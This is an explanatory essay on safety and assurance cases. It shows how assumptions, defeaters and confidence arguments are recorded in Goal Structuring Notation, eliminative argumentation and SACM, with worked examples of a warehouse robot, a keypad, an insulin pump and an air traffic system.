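# Defeaters and confidence arguments: tracing which assumptions an assurance case depends on

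## What is an assurance case, and where do its assumptions appear?

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. It is called a safety case when the property is safety. Every such argument depends on assumptions, and if one is false, the conclusion can lose its support without anyone noticing. To deal with this, engineers record specific reasons to doubt part of the argument as defeaters, and explain why part of it deserves trust in confidence arguments. They need to know where the assumptions are before they can use either.

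Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, traces safety cases to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. The rail, car, nuclear, aviation, medical, oil and defence industries now use them, and in some industries the law requires one. In Australia, for instance, nobody may build or operate an offshore petroleum facility without a safety case in force for that stage of its life.

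The developer or operator of a system normally writes its assurance case. Readers include certification bodies, auditors, regulators, customers and sometimes the public. According to *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), written by engineers in the Assurance Case Working Group of the UK's Safety-Critical Systems Club, the main purpose of the case is to communicate the argument and its evidence to these readers, who use it to decide whether to deploy, change or retire the system. The guidance quotes an international definition that includes "explicit assumptions" in the case, along with the argument and evidence.

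After a Nimrod aircraft was lost over Afghanistan in 2006, Charles Haddon-Cave reviewed its safety case and found it "riddled with errors" and "virtually worthless as a safety tool". Hawkins draws on that review to argue that writers of safety cases commonly start from the belief that the system is safe and look for evidence to support that belief. Writers who do this can easily overlook assumptions, because nobody has set out to argue for them.

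### Claims, argument steps and evidence

Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, divides a case into a claim, the evidence about the system, and an argument that the evidence is enough to establish the claim. The argument is a hierarchy of steps. Each step justifies one claim from items of evidence or from lower-level claims, and each has the same logical form:

p₁ AND p₂ AND … AND pₙ IMPLIES c

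Here c is the claim and the p's are its premises. True premises guarantee the claim in a deductive step but only make it likely in an inductive one. Most practitioners regard safety arguments as inductive throughout. Rushby disagrees and would confine the uncertainty to the steps that lead from evidence to a claim. He argues that nobody has a good way to measure how much doubt the other steps would add if they were inductive.

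Saying that a step holds "assuming a" means that a IMPLIES (p₁ AND … AND pₙ IMPLIES c), which is logically equivalent to a AND p₁ AND … AND pₙ IMPLIES c. The assumption is therefore another premise, and if it is false, it undermines the step as much as a false subclaim would. It differs from the other premises only in that the case offers no further argument for it.

### A warehouse robot

In a hypothetical warehouse, a learned planner, meaning software trained on data, drives a robot. Nobody has proved anything about the planner. A much simpler program, the governor, can override it. Engineers have formally verified the governor, meaning they have proved a theorem about how it behaves. The governor brakes by the time the measured gap to a stationary obstacle falls to 1.1 m. Under the theorem, the robot stops before it reaches the obstacle if five premises hold.

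| Premise | Bound in the theorem | Where the guarantee fails, with the other premises at their limits |
|---|---|---|
| P1, braking | at least 3 m/s² | about 2.86 m/s² |
| P2, delay before braking starts | at most 0.1 s | about 0.117 s |
| P3, range error | at most 0.2 m | about 0.233 m |
| P4, speed | at most 2 m/s | about 2.04 m/s |
| P5, aisle width | at least 2 m | nowhere: the proof never uses it |

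The sensor may overstate the gap by 0.2 m, so when it reads 1.1 m the true gap is at least 0.9 m. The robot covers up to 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 m before the brakes act. Braking from speed v at deceleration b takes a distance of v²/(2b), which here is 2²/(2 × 3) = 0.667 m. The robot therefore needs 0.867 m to stop and has 0.9 m, a margin of about 3 cm. If the brakes deliver only 2 m/s², the braking distance grows to 1 m and the total to 1.2 m, so the guarantee fails.

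Researchers have proved theorems much like this one. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, used the theorem prover KeYmaera to show that a robot never runs into an obstacle while moving if it brakes unless the measured distance exceeds

v²/(2b) + Vv/b + Δ + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + ε(v + V))

In this formula, v is the robot's speed, b its minimum braking, ε its longest reaction delay, Δ the largest error in its measured position, V the obstacle's top speed and A the robot's maximum acceleration. For the warehouse, V is zero because the obstacle is stationary, and A can be set to zero because P4 already caps the speed. With the range error as Δ, the formula gives 0.667 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.067 m, just under the governor's 1.1 m.

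### Goal Structuring Notation

Many engineers draw their arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which began at the University of York in the early 1990s. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) gives the current definition. GSN has six main elements, shown here with example entries for the robot.

| Element | What it holds | Robot example |
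|---|---|---|
| Goal | a claim | "The robot does not hit stationary obstacles in the warehouse" |
| Strategy | a description of how lower goals support a higher one | "Argument from the governor's braking, whatever the planner commands" |
| Solution | a reference to an item of evidence | "Stopping proof" |
| Context | a definition, or a reference to information elsewhere | "Warehouse: the site in the floor plan" |
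| Assumption | a statement deliberately left without support | "The floor is dry" |
| Justification | a reason for choosing a claim or strategy | "The governor is simple enough to verify" |

Two kinds of arrow join the elements. A "supported by" arrow represents the reasoning, and runs from a goal to the goals, strategies or solutions beneath it, or from a strategy to its goals. An "in context of" arrow runs from a goal or strategy to a context, assumption or justification. The arrows must not form a loop, because a goal would then support itself.

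Two lower goals might support the top goal of the robot's assurance case. The first is that the governor stops the robot before it reaches a stationary obstacle, and the stopping proof is the solution under it. The second is that the planner cannot cancel the governor's brake command.

An assumption attached to a goal or strategy applies to the whole argument below it, so the developer doesn't have to repeat it there. Context works the same way, but a justification applies only to the element it is attached to. The rule for assumptions and context keeps diagrams small, but a reviewer who opens a large case in the middle may be reading claims that depend on an assumption several pages earlier.

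GSN records what an author asserts, and the working group says that drawing an argument does not make it true. The group asks reviewers to understand the argument first, then check its form, then check that it is stated fully enough, and only then criticise it and audit the evidence. Reviewers often struggle with the first step and have to do what the group calls "industrial archaeology" to find the argument.

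### Four places for an assumption

The easiest assumptions to find are those written in assumption nodes. For example, "The floor is dry" appears in its own oval marked with the letter A, and a reviewer can ask who checked it.

Other assumptions are in the wording of a claim or a context element. The robot's top goal covers only "stationary obstacles", so the argument leaves out moving ones such as forklifts and pedestrians. The claim states this limit, but a manager who reads it as "the robot does not hit things" has missed a major condition. Context elements are harder to interpret because readers disagree about what they do. In *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context*, Graydon (2014) found three possible readings of a context element that cites a system's definition. It might assert that the real system matches the definition, which is a claim somebody has to check. It might also only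 identify the system the argument is about or point to a document for further details, and neither of these readings makes a claim that needs checking.

Graydon gives a hypothetical example of how this could go wrong, in which an argument cites a list of hazards as context. One reviewer takes the citation as an explanation of a term, so he sees nothing to verify. A colleague working on another part of the argument takes it as a claim that the list is complete, and assumes someone has already verified it. Neither checks the list, and the system goes into service with a hazard missing. Readers could make the same mistake with the robot's floor plan. One may think it only identifies the site, while another takes it as a claim that the aisles are still where the plan shows them.

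An assurance case can also depend on an assumption in an inference that nobody has written out. GSN lets an author connect a goal directly to its subgoals without a strategy or a justification, and Rushby warns that different readers may then fill in different reasoning. In his example, from an earlier edition of the GSN standard, the argument concludes that all the hazards are under control because each of three hazards has been eliminated or made rare enough. This step ignores combinations of hazards and assumes the hazards are independent, but the diagram has no node for either point. In the robot's case, the step from "the governor stops the robot in time" to "the robot does not hit anything stationary" has a similar gap. Mitsch and colleagues treat a robot as a single point, so its shape has to be added to the obstacles. If the warehouse theorem does the same and the developers forget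 to add the shape, a pallet that sticks out 30 cm ahead of the sensor would extend ten times as far as the 3 cm margin.

The last place assumptions appear is inside a proof that the case cites as evidence. The same example in the GSN standard supports the goal "Hazard H1 has been eliminated" with a circle containing only the words "Formal Verification". Rushby rewrites the example as text and, at this step, calls for an explanation of "how the formal text relates to reality", which the diagram omits. Every premise of the proof is an assumption of the safety case until someone supports it. Mitsch and colleagues, for example, state that collisions never occur "as long as the robot fits to the model", but their proof cannot establish that a real robot does fit.

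These premises are awkward to show in core GSN. Its rules allow an "in context of" arrow from a goal or a strategy, but not from a solution, so a developer cannot attach P1 to the proof that depends on it. The nearest place to attach it is the goal above. The diagram also doesn't connect "the floor is dry" with P1, although a wet floor is one of the more likely reasons for braking to fall below 3 m/s².

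### Two kinds of dependence

Saying that the stopping claim "depends on" P1 to P5 could mean two things. A claim has argument dependence on an assumption if its recorded argument uses the assumption, and truth dependence if the claim would be false if the assumption did not hold.

The claim that the governor stops the robot in time at every speed, delay and range error that P2 to P4 allow can be true even when P1 is false. If wear reduces the braking to 2.9 m/s², P1 is false, so the theorem no longer applies and the recorded argument fails. But the robot still stops in 0.2 + 4/5.8 = 0.89 m, within the 0.9 m available. The claim therefore has argument dependence on P1 but no truth dependence on P1 as written. Its truth requires braking above about 2.86 m/s², so at 2 m/s² both the argument and the claim fail.

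The overhanging pallet is the opposite case. The top goal, that the robot does not hit stationary obstacles, can be false if a load sticks out in front, so it has truth dependence on there being no such load. Loads do not appear anywhere in the recorded argument, so someone could trace every arrow in the diagram without finding the problem.

P5 raises a smaller but probably common difficulty. If an aisle is 1.8 m wide, P5 is false but the stopping distance does not change. A reviewer who has only the theorem's statement must conclude that the theorem no longer applies, because P5 is one of its hypotheses, while a reviewer who can inspect the proof will see that no step uses P5 and can remove it. The claim has no truth dependence on P5. It will appear to have argument dependence on P5 if the developers recorded all the theorem's hypotheses, but not if they recorded only the premises its proof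 used.

A reader can trace argument dependence through the written case if the developers recorded enough. Truth dependence is a fact about the robot and the warehouse, so finding it takes measurement, modelling or someone who thinks to ask about pallets. Tracing argument dependence is still useful because, when a maintenance report puts the braking at 2.5 m/s², the operator needs to know at once which claims have lost their support and can't learn that from a circle marked "Stopping proof". How can the case record which of its claims rest on P1 to P5?

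## How does eliminative argumentation turn doubts into a structure?

Eliminative argumentation supports a claim by listing the reasons it might be false and eliminating them with evidence or further argument. A developer can record that a claim rests on a premise by writing the premise as a doubt, such as "unless the brakes are too weak", which the case must then answer. The method comes from the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University. *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2012) based it on two older ideas. Francis Bacon's eliminative induction explains why removing doubts should increase confidence, and philosophers' work on defeasible reasoning provides a way to look for the doubts.

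### Bacon, Pollock and the kinds of doubt

Bacon distrusted induction that only adds up favourable examples, because one contrary example can overturn it. In the *Novum Organum* (1620, IntraText translation), he asks for an induction that works "by proper rejections and exclusions" and draws a positive conclusion only after enough negatives. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen later turned this idea into a scale on which support for a hypothesis rises with each reason for doubt eliminated. A detective can eliminate rival suspects, but an assurance case has only one top claim, so the SEI researchers eliminate reasons to doubt that claim.

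Reasoning is defeasible when its premises support a conclusion without guaranteeing it, so new information can overturn the conclusion even if the premises remain true. John Pollock, in *Defeasible Reasoning*, traces the subject to H. L. A. Hart's 1948 work on law. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*, Stephen Toulmin then built on Hart and distinguished an argument's warrant, the rule that leads from the data to the claim, from the rebuttals that defeat it.

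Pollock's own contribution was to distinguish two ways of defeating an argument. Suppose someone has seen many white swans and concludes that all swans are white. A black swan in Australia is a rebutting defeater, because it gives a reason to deny the conclusion. The reason need not be conclusive. If Herbert, an ornithologist, reports that not all swans are white, his report is also a rebutting defeater, even though he could be mistaken. If Simon, who is reliable, then says that Herbert is incompetent, Simon's remark is an undercutting defeater, because it removes the reason to infer that the statement is true from the fact that Herbert made it. It gives no reason to think the statement is false, since an incompetent ornithologist can be right by accident. With Herbert's testimony undercut, the original conclusion about swans stands again. *Justification and Defeat* (Pollock, 1994) gives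 a shorter example, in which an object looks red but is under a red light. The light is no evidence that the object isn't red, but it means that looking red is no longer a good reason to think that it is.

If the warehouse robot brakes at 2.9 m/s², premise P1 is false but the robot still stops in time, so discovering this would undercut the argument without rebutting the claim. If it brakes at only 2 m/s², it doesn't stop in time, so the discovery would also rebut the claim.

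Goodenough and colleagues at the SEI added undermining defeaters, which attack a premise, to Pollock's scheme. They took the idea from *An abstract framework for argumentation with structured arguments*, by the computer scientist Henry Prakken. Pollock thought his two kinds of defeater were enough, but he took the starting points of an argument, such as perceptions, as given. A safety case starts from test reports and logs, which can be wrong or out of date. Goodenough and colleagues also made the definition of a rebutting defeater stricter. In their 2012 report, a true rebutting defeater makes the claim false, so Herbert's word alone would not qualify.

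Their third change shifts the burden of proof. For Pollock, a conclusion stands until somebody has a good argument for a defeater, but in the SEI method, a merely possible defeater is a reason for doubt until somebody eliminates it. This suits safety work, where a lack of reports of weak brakes is a poor reason to trust the brakes.

### A keypad argument, node by node

A year later, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein's *Eliminative Induction* presented these ideas in a diagram called a confidence map. It has four kinds of node: claims, evidence, inference rules and defeaters. Claims and evidence are familiar from GSN. An inference rule states, in the form "if X, then Y", why the evidence or the lower nodes are enough. Rebutting defeaters attack claims, undermining defeaters attack evidence, and undercutting defeaters attack inference rules. Rebutting and undercutting defeaters begin with "Unless",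 and undermining defeaters begin with "But".

Their example concerns a keypad on which users enter the settings of a medical device. The claim is "Keypad markings are unambiguous". The developers begin by asking what would show it to be false, and write two rebutting defeaters:

- unless an analysis of the design reveals ambiguities
- unless users have made errors because they misread the keys

They counter the first defeater with evidence from a design review that found no ambiguities. They then ask how that evidence might be invalid and add the undermining defeater "But the reviewed design is not the current design".

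Valid evidence can still be insufficient. To check for this, the developers write out the inference rule they have been using, "If a review reveals no ambiguities, the markings are unambiguous." Next they look for circumstances in which the first half is true but the second half is doubtful. A careless review could miss ambiguities, so they add "Unless the review process was deficient". They answer this doubt by claiming that the review followed accepted practice for studying how people use such devices.

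The developers could doubt that claim too, but instead they end the branch with a shaded circle, called a terminator, to show that they consider the claim obvious enough that no further doubt would be credible. The circle doesn't prove the claim, but it lets a reviewer who disagrees see exactly where the developers stopped.

The second branch addresses the doubt about user errors with logs that show none. In the GSN version of the same case, the branch stops at the logs, but the confidence map adds one doubt about whether the logs are accurate and three about whether clean logs are enough. Six specific doubts remain at the ends of the branches.

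| Doubt | Kind | State |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewed design is not the current one | undermining | eliminated |
| The review process was deficient | undercutting | eliminated |
| The logs are inaccurate | undermining | eliminated |
| There were too few user trials | undercutting | eliminated |
| The users in the trials were atypical | undercutting | open |
| The conditions of use were atypical | undercutting | open |

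When an investigation confirms a doubt, developers can respond in the ways that Goodenough (2015) lists in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*: fix the system, restrict the claim, show that the counterevidence is mistaken or accept lower confidence. For example, if a system fails a test below freezing, they might claim only that it works above freezing. The failed test then no longer counts against the claim, but the operator must use the system only above freezing.

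Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein described the method at length in a 2015 SEI report under the name *Eliminative Argumentation*, and BlackBerry QNX used it for the 2018 certification of its operating system.

### What does "four out of six" mean?

Goodenough and colleagues write confidence in a claim as i|n, meaning that evidence or argument has eliminated i of the n known doubts. Cohen called this a Baconian probability, to distinguish it from the ordinary, or Pascalian, kind. Four of the keypad claim's six doubts are eliminated, so their confidence in it is 4|6, read as "four out of six". They leave out the two rebutting defeaters higher up because the more specific doubts have replaced them.

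The expression is not a fraction, and reducing 2|4 to 1|2 would hide the fact that two doubts are still open. 0|n means that nobody has yet eliminated any reason to doubt the claim, not that the claim is false. n|n means that no known doubt remains, but it does not prove the claim.

The 2012 report uses a program with four blocks of code to show what the count captures. The claim is that no block contains an error that makes it fail every time it runs. Suppose each block has a one-in-a-thousand chance of such an error. Before testing, the probability that all four are sound is 0.999⁴, or about 0.996. A single test then runs three of the blocks successfully, which raises the probability to 0.999. That increase looks small, but the Baconian count for the four rebutting defeaters goes from 0|4 to 3|4, and the remaining doubt is about the one block that has not been run.

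Counting eliminated doubts also separates useful evidence from padding, because a test that eliminates no doubt adds no confidence. Goodenough and colleagues argue that if 15,000 successful tests are enough to eliminate a doubt about the failure rate, 30,000 would not increase confidence further. A statistician would disagree, since the extra tests support a lower failure rate. Under the SEI approach, developers would put that lower rate into the claim and list the doubts about it.

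For a claim higher in the case, the researchers combine the doubts about its subclaims, count any shared doubt once and add the doubts about the step that joins the subclaims. In the program example, the developers have eliminated three of four rebutting defeaters, the only undercutting defeater and none of three undermining defeaters, so the claim has four of its eight defeaters eliminated, written 4|8.

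### Unequal and unlisted doubts

Counting eliminated defeaters gives every doubt the same weight, even though some matter more than others. Suppose the warehouse developers write one defeater for each of the robot's five premises and eliminate four. The stopping claim then scores 4|5 whether the open doubt is about the brakes or about the width of the aisle, which has no effect on stopping.

The SEI researchers conceded this in 2012, writing that the number should take account of how likely or important each defeater is, but they left the problem for later work. In 2013 they replied that the denominator is "not so interesting" and that a reader should look at the open doubts and decide which deserve more effort. By 2015 Goodenough was describing a defeater as having a probability of elimination, which counterevidence could reduce, so elimination no longer had to be all or nothing.

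The 2013 reply is reasonable, but it relies mostly on the list rather than the number. The researchers themselves point out another weakness, which is that the number depends on how the argument is divided. Their four-block program has only two paths through it, so they could have argued that neither path contains an error instead of arguing block by block. The same successful test would then score 1|2 instead of 3|4, although one doubt remains in both cases. They conclude that nobody should compare the scores of different arguments. A regulator therefore could not sensibly demand a score of, say, 9|10, because a developer could reach it by dividing the easy doubts into smaller ones.

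Doubts that nobody has listed are a more serious problem. A team that lists three doubts and eliminates them all reaches 3|3, which the SEI researchers call "total (Baconian) confidence". A more careful team that lists ten and eliminates eight reaches only 8|10, though it may well know more about its system.

Goodenough and colleagues accept that no list of defeaters is ever complete. They compare such a list to a hazard analysis, which engineers also revise as they learn more, and argue that safety case authors always stop at some point, when they judge that they have considered enough. In their view, the method only makes that stopping point easier to review. It also lets authors include the doubt about completeness in the argument. For example, one level above the claim about markings, the keypad case includes the inference that entry errors are under control because the developers have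 dealt with every design error they identified. The undercutting defeater on that step is that the developers may have missed some design errors.

Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation* that listing doubts does not by itself cure confirmation bias. Listing doubts replaces the question of whether the subclaims are enough with the question of whether all doubts have been identified, which needs its own argument. For a list of the ways a component can fail, that argument might appeal to experienced analysts and a systematic method, with some doubt left over. Recording the leftover doubt as "We may have missed something" does not correct the count of doubts, n, because it adds only one, however many the team has missed.

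### Doubts that are only partly eliminated

Evidence for a safety case arrives over months or years, and an early test may weaken a doubt without removing it. Diemert and colleagues designed a pattern called incremental assurance for this situation. The pattern places a defeater above the evidence and claims expected to counter it, including any not yet available. One or more inference rules then assign each combination the level of confidence it would justify (unknown, low, moderate or high).

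Their simplest example is a doubt that a sorting routine has a defect. Code inspection and unit tests together justify only moderate confidence that it has none, since neither can show that defects are absent. A formal proof would raise the confidence to high. The inspection and test results are marked "OK", for evidence accepted without further doubt, and the proof is marked "UNA", for unavailable. Two other marks are "UND", for a node not yet developed, and "Res", for an accepted residual doubt. A reader can therefore see what evidence is missing and how much confidence it would add.

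The larger example grew out of a safety case by Raytheon Canada for an air traffic system it delivered to Nav Canada, the country's air navigation service. Controllers assign each aircraft a radar code, which the software uses to match data to aircraft. If two aircraft share a code, the altitude of one could appear beside the other. The claim is that codes in the controlled airspace are unique, except for duplications that last less than a tolerable X seconds.

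One defeater is that an aircraft may arrive from another airspace with a code already in use. The response is to claim that the system detects the duplicate and that the duplication ends within the interval. Software tests, simulations and historical field data support the detection claim. The simulations raise two further doubts: the models may not represent the real system, and the runs may not cover enough operating conditions.

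Two items of evidence bear on the doubt about coverage. The first, that the simulation scripts come from real operations, is available. The second, an analysis that would show the scripts include the known hazardous scenarios, is not. The paper's rules give low confidence with the scripts alone and high confidence once the analysis is added, so confidence is currently low. This weakens the simulation evidence, which weakens the detection claim, and the paper concludes that the original doubt about arriving aircraft cannot be resolved with high confidence. Anyone can trace this limit near the top of the argument to the missing analysis four levels down.

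The pattern partly answers the objection about unequal doubts, because a rule can give a proof more weight than an inspection. But the levels and the amount of residual doubt that a rule allows are both matters of engineering judgement. Diemert and colleagues describe the formal calculation as a subject of continuing research. Their fragment illustrates the notation but does not test whether the judgements in it are good. The pattern does let a reviewer challenge those judgements by attaching an undercutting defeater to any rule. Field reports of misbehaviour can also be included as counterevidence, with a rule for how far they reduce confidence.

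### From an unstated condition to a visible node

Writing out the inference rule does the most to expose assumptions. A GSN diagram has only an arrow from the stopping claim to the stopping proof, while an eliminative argument includes the rule that if the theorem holds, the robot stops in time. The possible failure of each premise of the theorem then becomes an undercutting defeater of the rule, for example "Unless the brakes deliver less than 3 m/s²". *Using a Perfect Argument in an Imperfect World* (Goodenough and Weinstock, 2015) gives a general schema of this kind for proofs.

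The developers could answer the doubt about braking with monthly brake tests, on the rule that brakes that pass the test will perform as well in service. That rule has its own exception: "Unless the floor in service is wetter than the test floor". The dry-floor assumption, which core GSN could not connect to P1, now sits directly below it. When a maintenance report records braking of 2.5 m/s², the operator can find the defeater it confirms and follow the branch upwards to every claim that has lost its support.

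The operator can still trace only argument dependence. A narrow aisle would make the defeater for P5 true and raise a false alarm, unless someone had already removed P5, which is an unused premise.

The overhanging pallet is a harder case. The developers also write down the step from "the governor stops the robot in time" to "the robot does not hit stationary obstacles" as a rule, and the method requires them to ask when the first could be true and the second false. They may think of a load that sticks out ahead of the sensor. That condition then becomes a node that later reviewers can see and maintenance staff can check. If nobody thinks of it, the robot can still drive a pallet into a shelf even after the developers have eliminated every doubt on their list.

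## How does Goal Structuring Notation record confidence and challenges?

Core GSN has no place for an author to explain why the stopping proof is enough, or for a reviewer to object. GSN's confidence extension lets an author mark a link or an element and write a separate argument for trusting it. The dialectic extension lets anyone draw an objection to any part of the diagram.

### Why split the argument in two?

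The confidence extension grew out of a proposal by Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (2011). They observed that most safety cases mix two kinds of statement. Some explain how the system controls a hazard, for example that the governor brakes before the robot reaches a shelf. Others explain why a reader should believe the first kind, for example that the testers followed the test procedure. Both are necessary, because evidence can mislead. For example, testers may run the wrong version of the software, cover too few cases or compare the results with faulty expectations.

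Authors who deal with all of this in one argument tend to include anything that passes a very loose test: "Does this have any possible bearing on the safety of the system?" Hawkins and colleagues say the resulting arguments ramble and lose their connection to risk. Authors add material "just in case", and there is so much of it that nobody notices when necessary parts are missing. Hawkins and colleagues note that Haddon-Cave's Nimrod review described many of the same problems, but they offer no survey of their own.

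Their remedy is an assured safety argument, which has two linked parts. The safety argument contains only claims about the system or its parts, and each claim must have a direct role in the causal chain to a hazard. The confidence argument contains the reasons to trust the safety argument, and most of its claims concern how people produced the documents and evidence. Every piece of it must belong to a particular point in the safety argument, which rules out general reassurance.

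### Assurance claim points

An author who draws a link in GSN makes one of three kinds of assertion. Hawkins and colleagues mark these assertions with assurance claim points, which they draw as small, named black rectangles on the links.

| Kind | What the confidence argument must show | Robot example |
|---|---|---|
| Asserted inference | The lower claims are enough to establish the higher one | Stopping in time, with a brake command the planner can't cancel, is enough to avoid stationary obstacles |
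| Asserted context | The context or assumption is appropriate here, and is trustworthy | The floor plan is for this warehouse, and it is accurate |
| Asserted solution | The evidence is appropriate to the claim, and is trustworthy | The proof applies to this robot, and the theorem prover made no mistake |

"Trustworthy" here means free from flaws. An accurate plan of the wrong warehouse would be trustworthy but not appropriate. Hawkins and colleagues treat the two properties separately because trustworthiness is usually easier to argue, and an author might otherwise leave out appropriateness.

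SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) adopted claim points and gave appropriateness and trustworthiness different positions. The square goes on the link for appropriateness and on the solution or context element itself for trustworthiness. An assumption such as "The floor is dry" doesn't refer to a document, so only its link can have a square. The confidence argument for that square can give reasons to believe the assumption.

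A claim point on the link to the stopping proof also lets the developers connect the proof to premise P1, the minimum braking, by putting P1 in the confidence argument for that link. Core GSN did not allow this connection.

### Assurance deficits

An assurance deficit is any gap in knowledge that prevents complete confidence in an assertion. The confidence argument has to persuade a sceptical reader that there are positive grounds for the assertion, that the author has identified the remaining deficits, and that those deficits are acceptable. In the 2011 paper's pattern, showing that a deficit is acceptable requires claiming that significant counter-evidence is unlikely to exist, that the rest of the safety argument isn't sensitive to the gap, or both.

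A deficit is less specific than a defeater, since it records only that nobody has looked for a problem. Suppose an argument claims that some software always returns a value, but nobody has analysed the code for infinite loops. Hawkins and colleagues suggest asking how likely it is that such an analysis would find one. The list of deficits therefore shows reviewers where counter-evidence might be, which narrows their search.

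Developers can reduce a deficit by changing the design, restricting how people use the system, adding an independent source of evidence to the safety argument, or producing more evidence for the confidence argument. They can't remove every deficit, so at some point they must judge that the effort already spent is in proportion to the risk.

### The insulin pump

Hawkins and colleagues illustrate the method with a hypothetical insulin pump. The top goal is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use, and the argument covers five hazards: low blood sugar, high blood sugar, electric shock, infection and allergic reaction. This level has five claim points. One is on the step from the hazards to the top goal, and the other four are on context elements, which cite the pump's design documents, the list of hazards, the types of patient and places of use, and the definitions of "adequately safe"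 and "routine use".

The paper develops the claim point for the design documents. Two deficits concern their trustworthiness, since the word processor may have corrupted the text or somebody may have cited the wrong version. A third concerns their appropriateness, since a patient may have altered the pump, and even sound documents would then no longer describe it.

The confidence argument's claims about the word processor are that users have reported no such faults and that testing the finished pump would expose an error in the documents. Its claims about alterations are that these patients are generally responsible, that nobody has reported tampering, and that the pump's own checks would very probably detect it. The lack of reports is weak support in both cases, so the argument relies mainly on the testing and the pump's checks. But the testing claim depends on tests "elsewhere in the argument",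 and the published fragment has no link to them. If the manufacturer later dropped some of those tests, a reviewer could follow every arrow from them without reaching the deficit they were supposed to make harmless.

One level down, the argument about low blood sugar divides the doses given around meals into those the patient commanded and those the patient did not. Every dose is one or the other, so the inference needs almost no defence. The definition of "commanded" needs defending because some pumps communicate by Bluetooth, and the definition might leave it unclear whether a dose triggered by an attacker counts. The claim point on the definition gives reviewers a reason to ask about such doses.

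Hawkins and colleagues accept that a large case may have too many links for each to get its own confidence argument. They would start with the links that matter most for reducing risk. So when a link has no claim point, a reader can't tell whether the case's writers trusted it, ran out of time or never considered it.

### Drawing a challenge

Version 3 of the standard also introduced the dialectic extension, which SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021) connects with Haddon-Cave's criticism of bias in safety cases. A challenge is an ordinary goal or solution with a dashed arrow to its target, which can be any element or link, including the arrow of another challenge. A solution used as a challenge refers to counter-evidence, while a goal used as a challenge states a counter-claim, and the challenge is complete only when that claim has its own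 argument and evidence. If the challenge succeeds, the author draws a cross over the target.

Suppose a maintenance report puts the warehouse robot's braking at 2.9 m/s², just under the 3 m/s² in P1. The report doesn't show any error in the proof, so the developers should challenge the link between the proof and the stopping claim rather than the proof itself. SCSC warns that it is "all too easy" to challenge valid evidence when the fault is in how the argument uses it. The stopping claim gets no cross, because the robot still stops in time. If braking were 2.5 m/s², the robot could need 1.0 m to stop, more than the 0.9 m available, so the report would defeat the claim as well as the link. Developers can therefore use crosses to distinguish a false claim from one that has only lost its supporting argument.

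GSN treats the links from a goal to several subgoals as a single inference, so nobody can challenge just one link as insufficient. Someone who wants to raise the overhanging pallet as an objection must challenge the strategy between the top goal and its subgoals, adding a strategy if the diagram has none.

The extension's labels could mislead a reader who knows Pollock's terms. In SCSC's guidance, a counter-claim "rebuts" its target and counter-evidence "undercuts" it, whatever the target is. For Pollock, a rebutting doubt concerns the conclusion and an undercutting doubt concerns the reasoning. Where the arrow ends is therefore a safer guide to the kind of doubt than the label. An unanswered challenge can also be misread, because its meaning varies. In SCSC's worked example, a challenge defeats its target as soon as it is drawn, and the target recovers only if a further challenge defeats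 the first. SCSC also allows a process in which the target stands until the team has resolved the doubt.

The working group acknowledges that it uses "rebut" and "undercut" inconsistently and has not clearly explained how the new extensions work together. It left both problems for the next version, which has not appeared. SCSC's page for the document, *The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) Standard*, still lists version 3 as the latest.

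### How far does a cross spread?

Suppose the developers of an assurance case attached the assumption "The floor is dry" to the top goal. A leaking roof then wets the warehouse floor, so they put a cross over the assumption. Which claims have lost their support?

The assumption's scope covers every part of the argument that is allowed to use it, whether or not that part does. For example, the claim that the planner cannot cancel the governor's brake command is in scope but has nothing to do with the floor. A program that put a cross over everything in scope would therefore raise false alarms.

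If the developers had attached the assumption to the stopping claim instead, its scope would be too small. Scope extends only down the diagram, so it would cover that claim and the proof below it but not the top goal above, which also loses support when the stopping claim does.

GSN arrows represent the claim that the subgoals together are enough to establish the goal, but they don't show whether each subgoal is necessary. Following the arrows upwards therefore doesn't show whether a goal still stands when one of its subgoals is defeated. In one of SCSC's examples, a goal has three supporting goals, which might argue from the product, the development process and experience in the field. When counter-evidence defeats one of them, experts judge that the goal still stands with weaker support. The robot's top goal has two subgoals drawn with the same arrows, but it needs both, because a governor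 that brakes in time doesn't help if the planner can cancel the command.

In another example, a challenge defeats the strategy connecting a goal to its subgoals. The experts still consider the goal true, so they don't mark it with a cross. However, the goal now has no support, and the argument needs repair. The robot's stopping claim is in the same position when the brakes deliver 2.9 m/s².

SCSC therefore leaves experts to judge how far defeat spreads, and suggests recording their reasons in the text that accompanies the diagram. Software can store these judgements while leaving people to make them. According to *Dialectic Extension*, part of the documentation for a GSN tool, the author writes "defeated: true" on each defeated element and names any defeated link by hand.

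### A machine-readable version

The Object Management Group (OMG), an industry standards body, publishes the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM), which defines assurance cases as data that engineering tools can process. OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2026) lists version 2.3, from October 2023, as the latest formal version. A beta of version 2.4 followed in September 2026.

| What an author wants to record | GSN version 3 | SACM 2.3 |
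|---|---|---|
| An assumption | an assumption node | "assumed", on a claim or a link |
| A defeat | a cross on an element or link | "defeated", on a claim or a link |
| Counter-evidence | a challenge arrow | an evidence link with a "counter" flag |
| Reasons for confidence | a claim point | a "metaClaim", meaning a claim about another assertion |

The largest difference, in the first row, is that an author using the notation in OMG's *Concrete Syntax (Graphical Notations) for the Argumentation Metamodel* can declare that an inference itself is assumed. GSN has no symbol for this. The warehouse developers could declare it for the step from "the governor stops the robot in time" to "the robot does not hit stationary obstacles". A reviewer would then know that nobody had argued for the step, even if nobody had yet thought of pallets.

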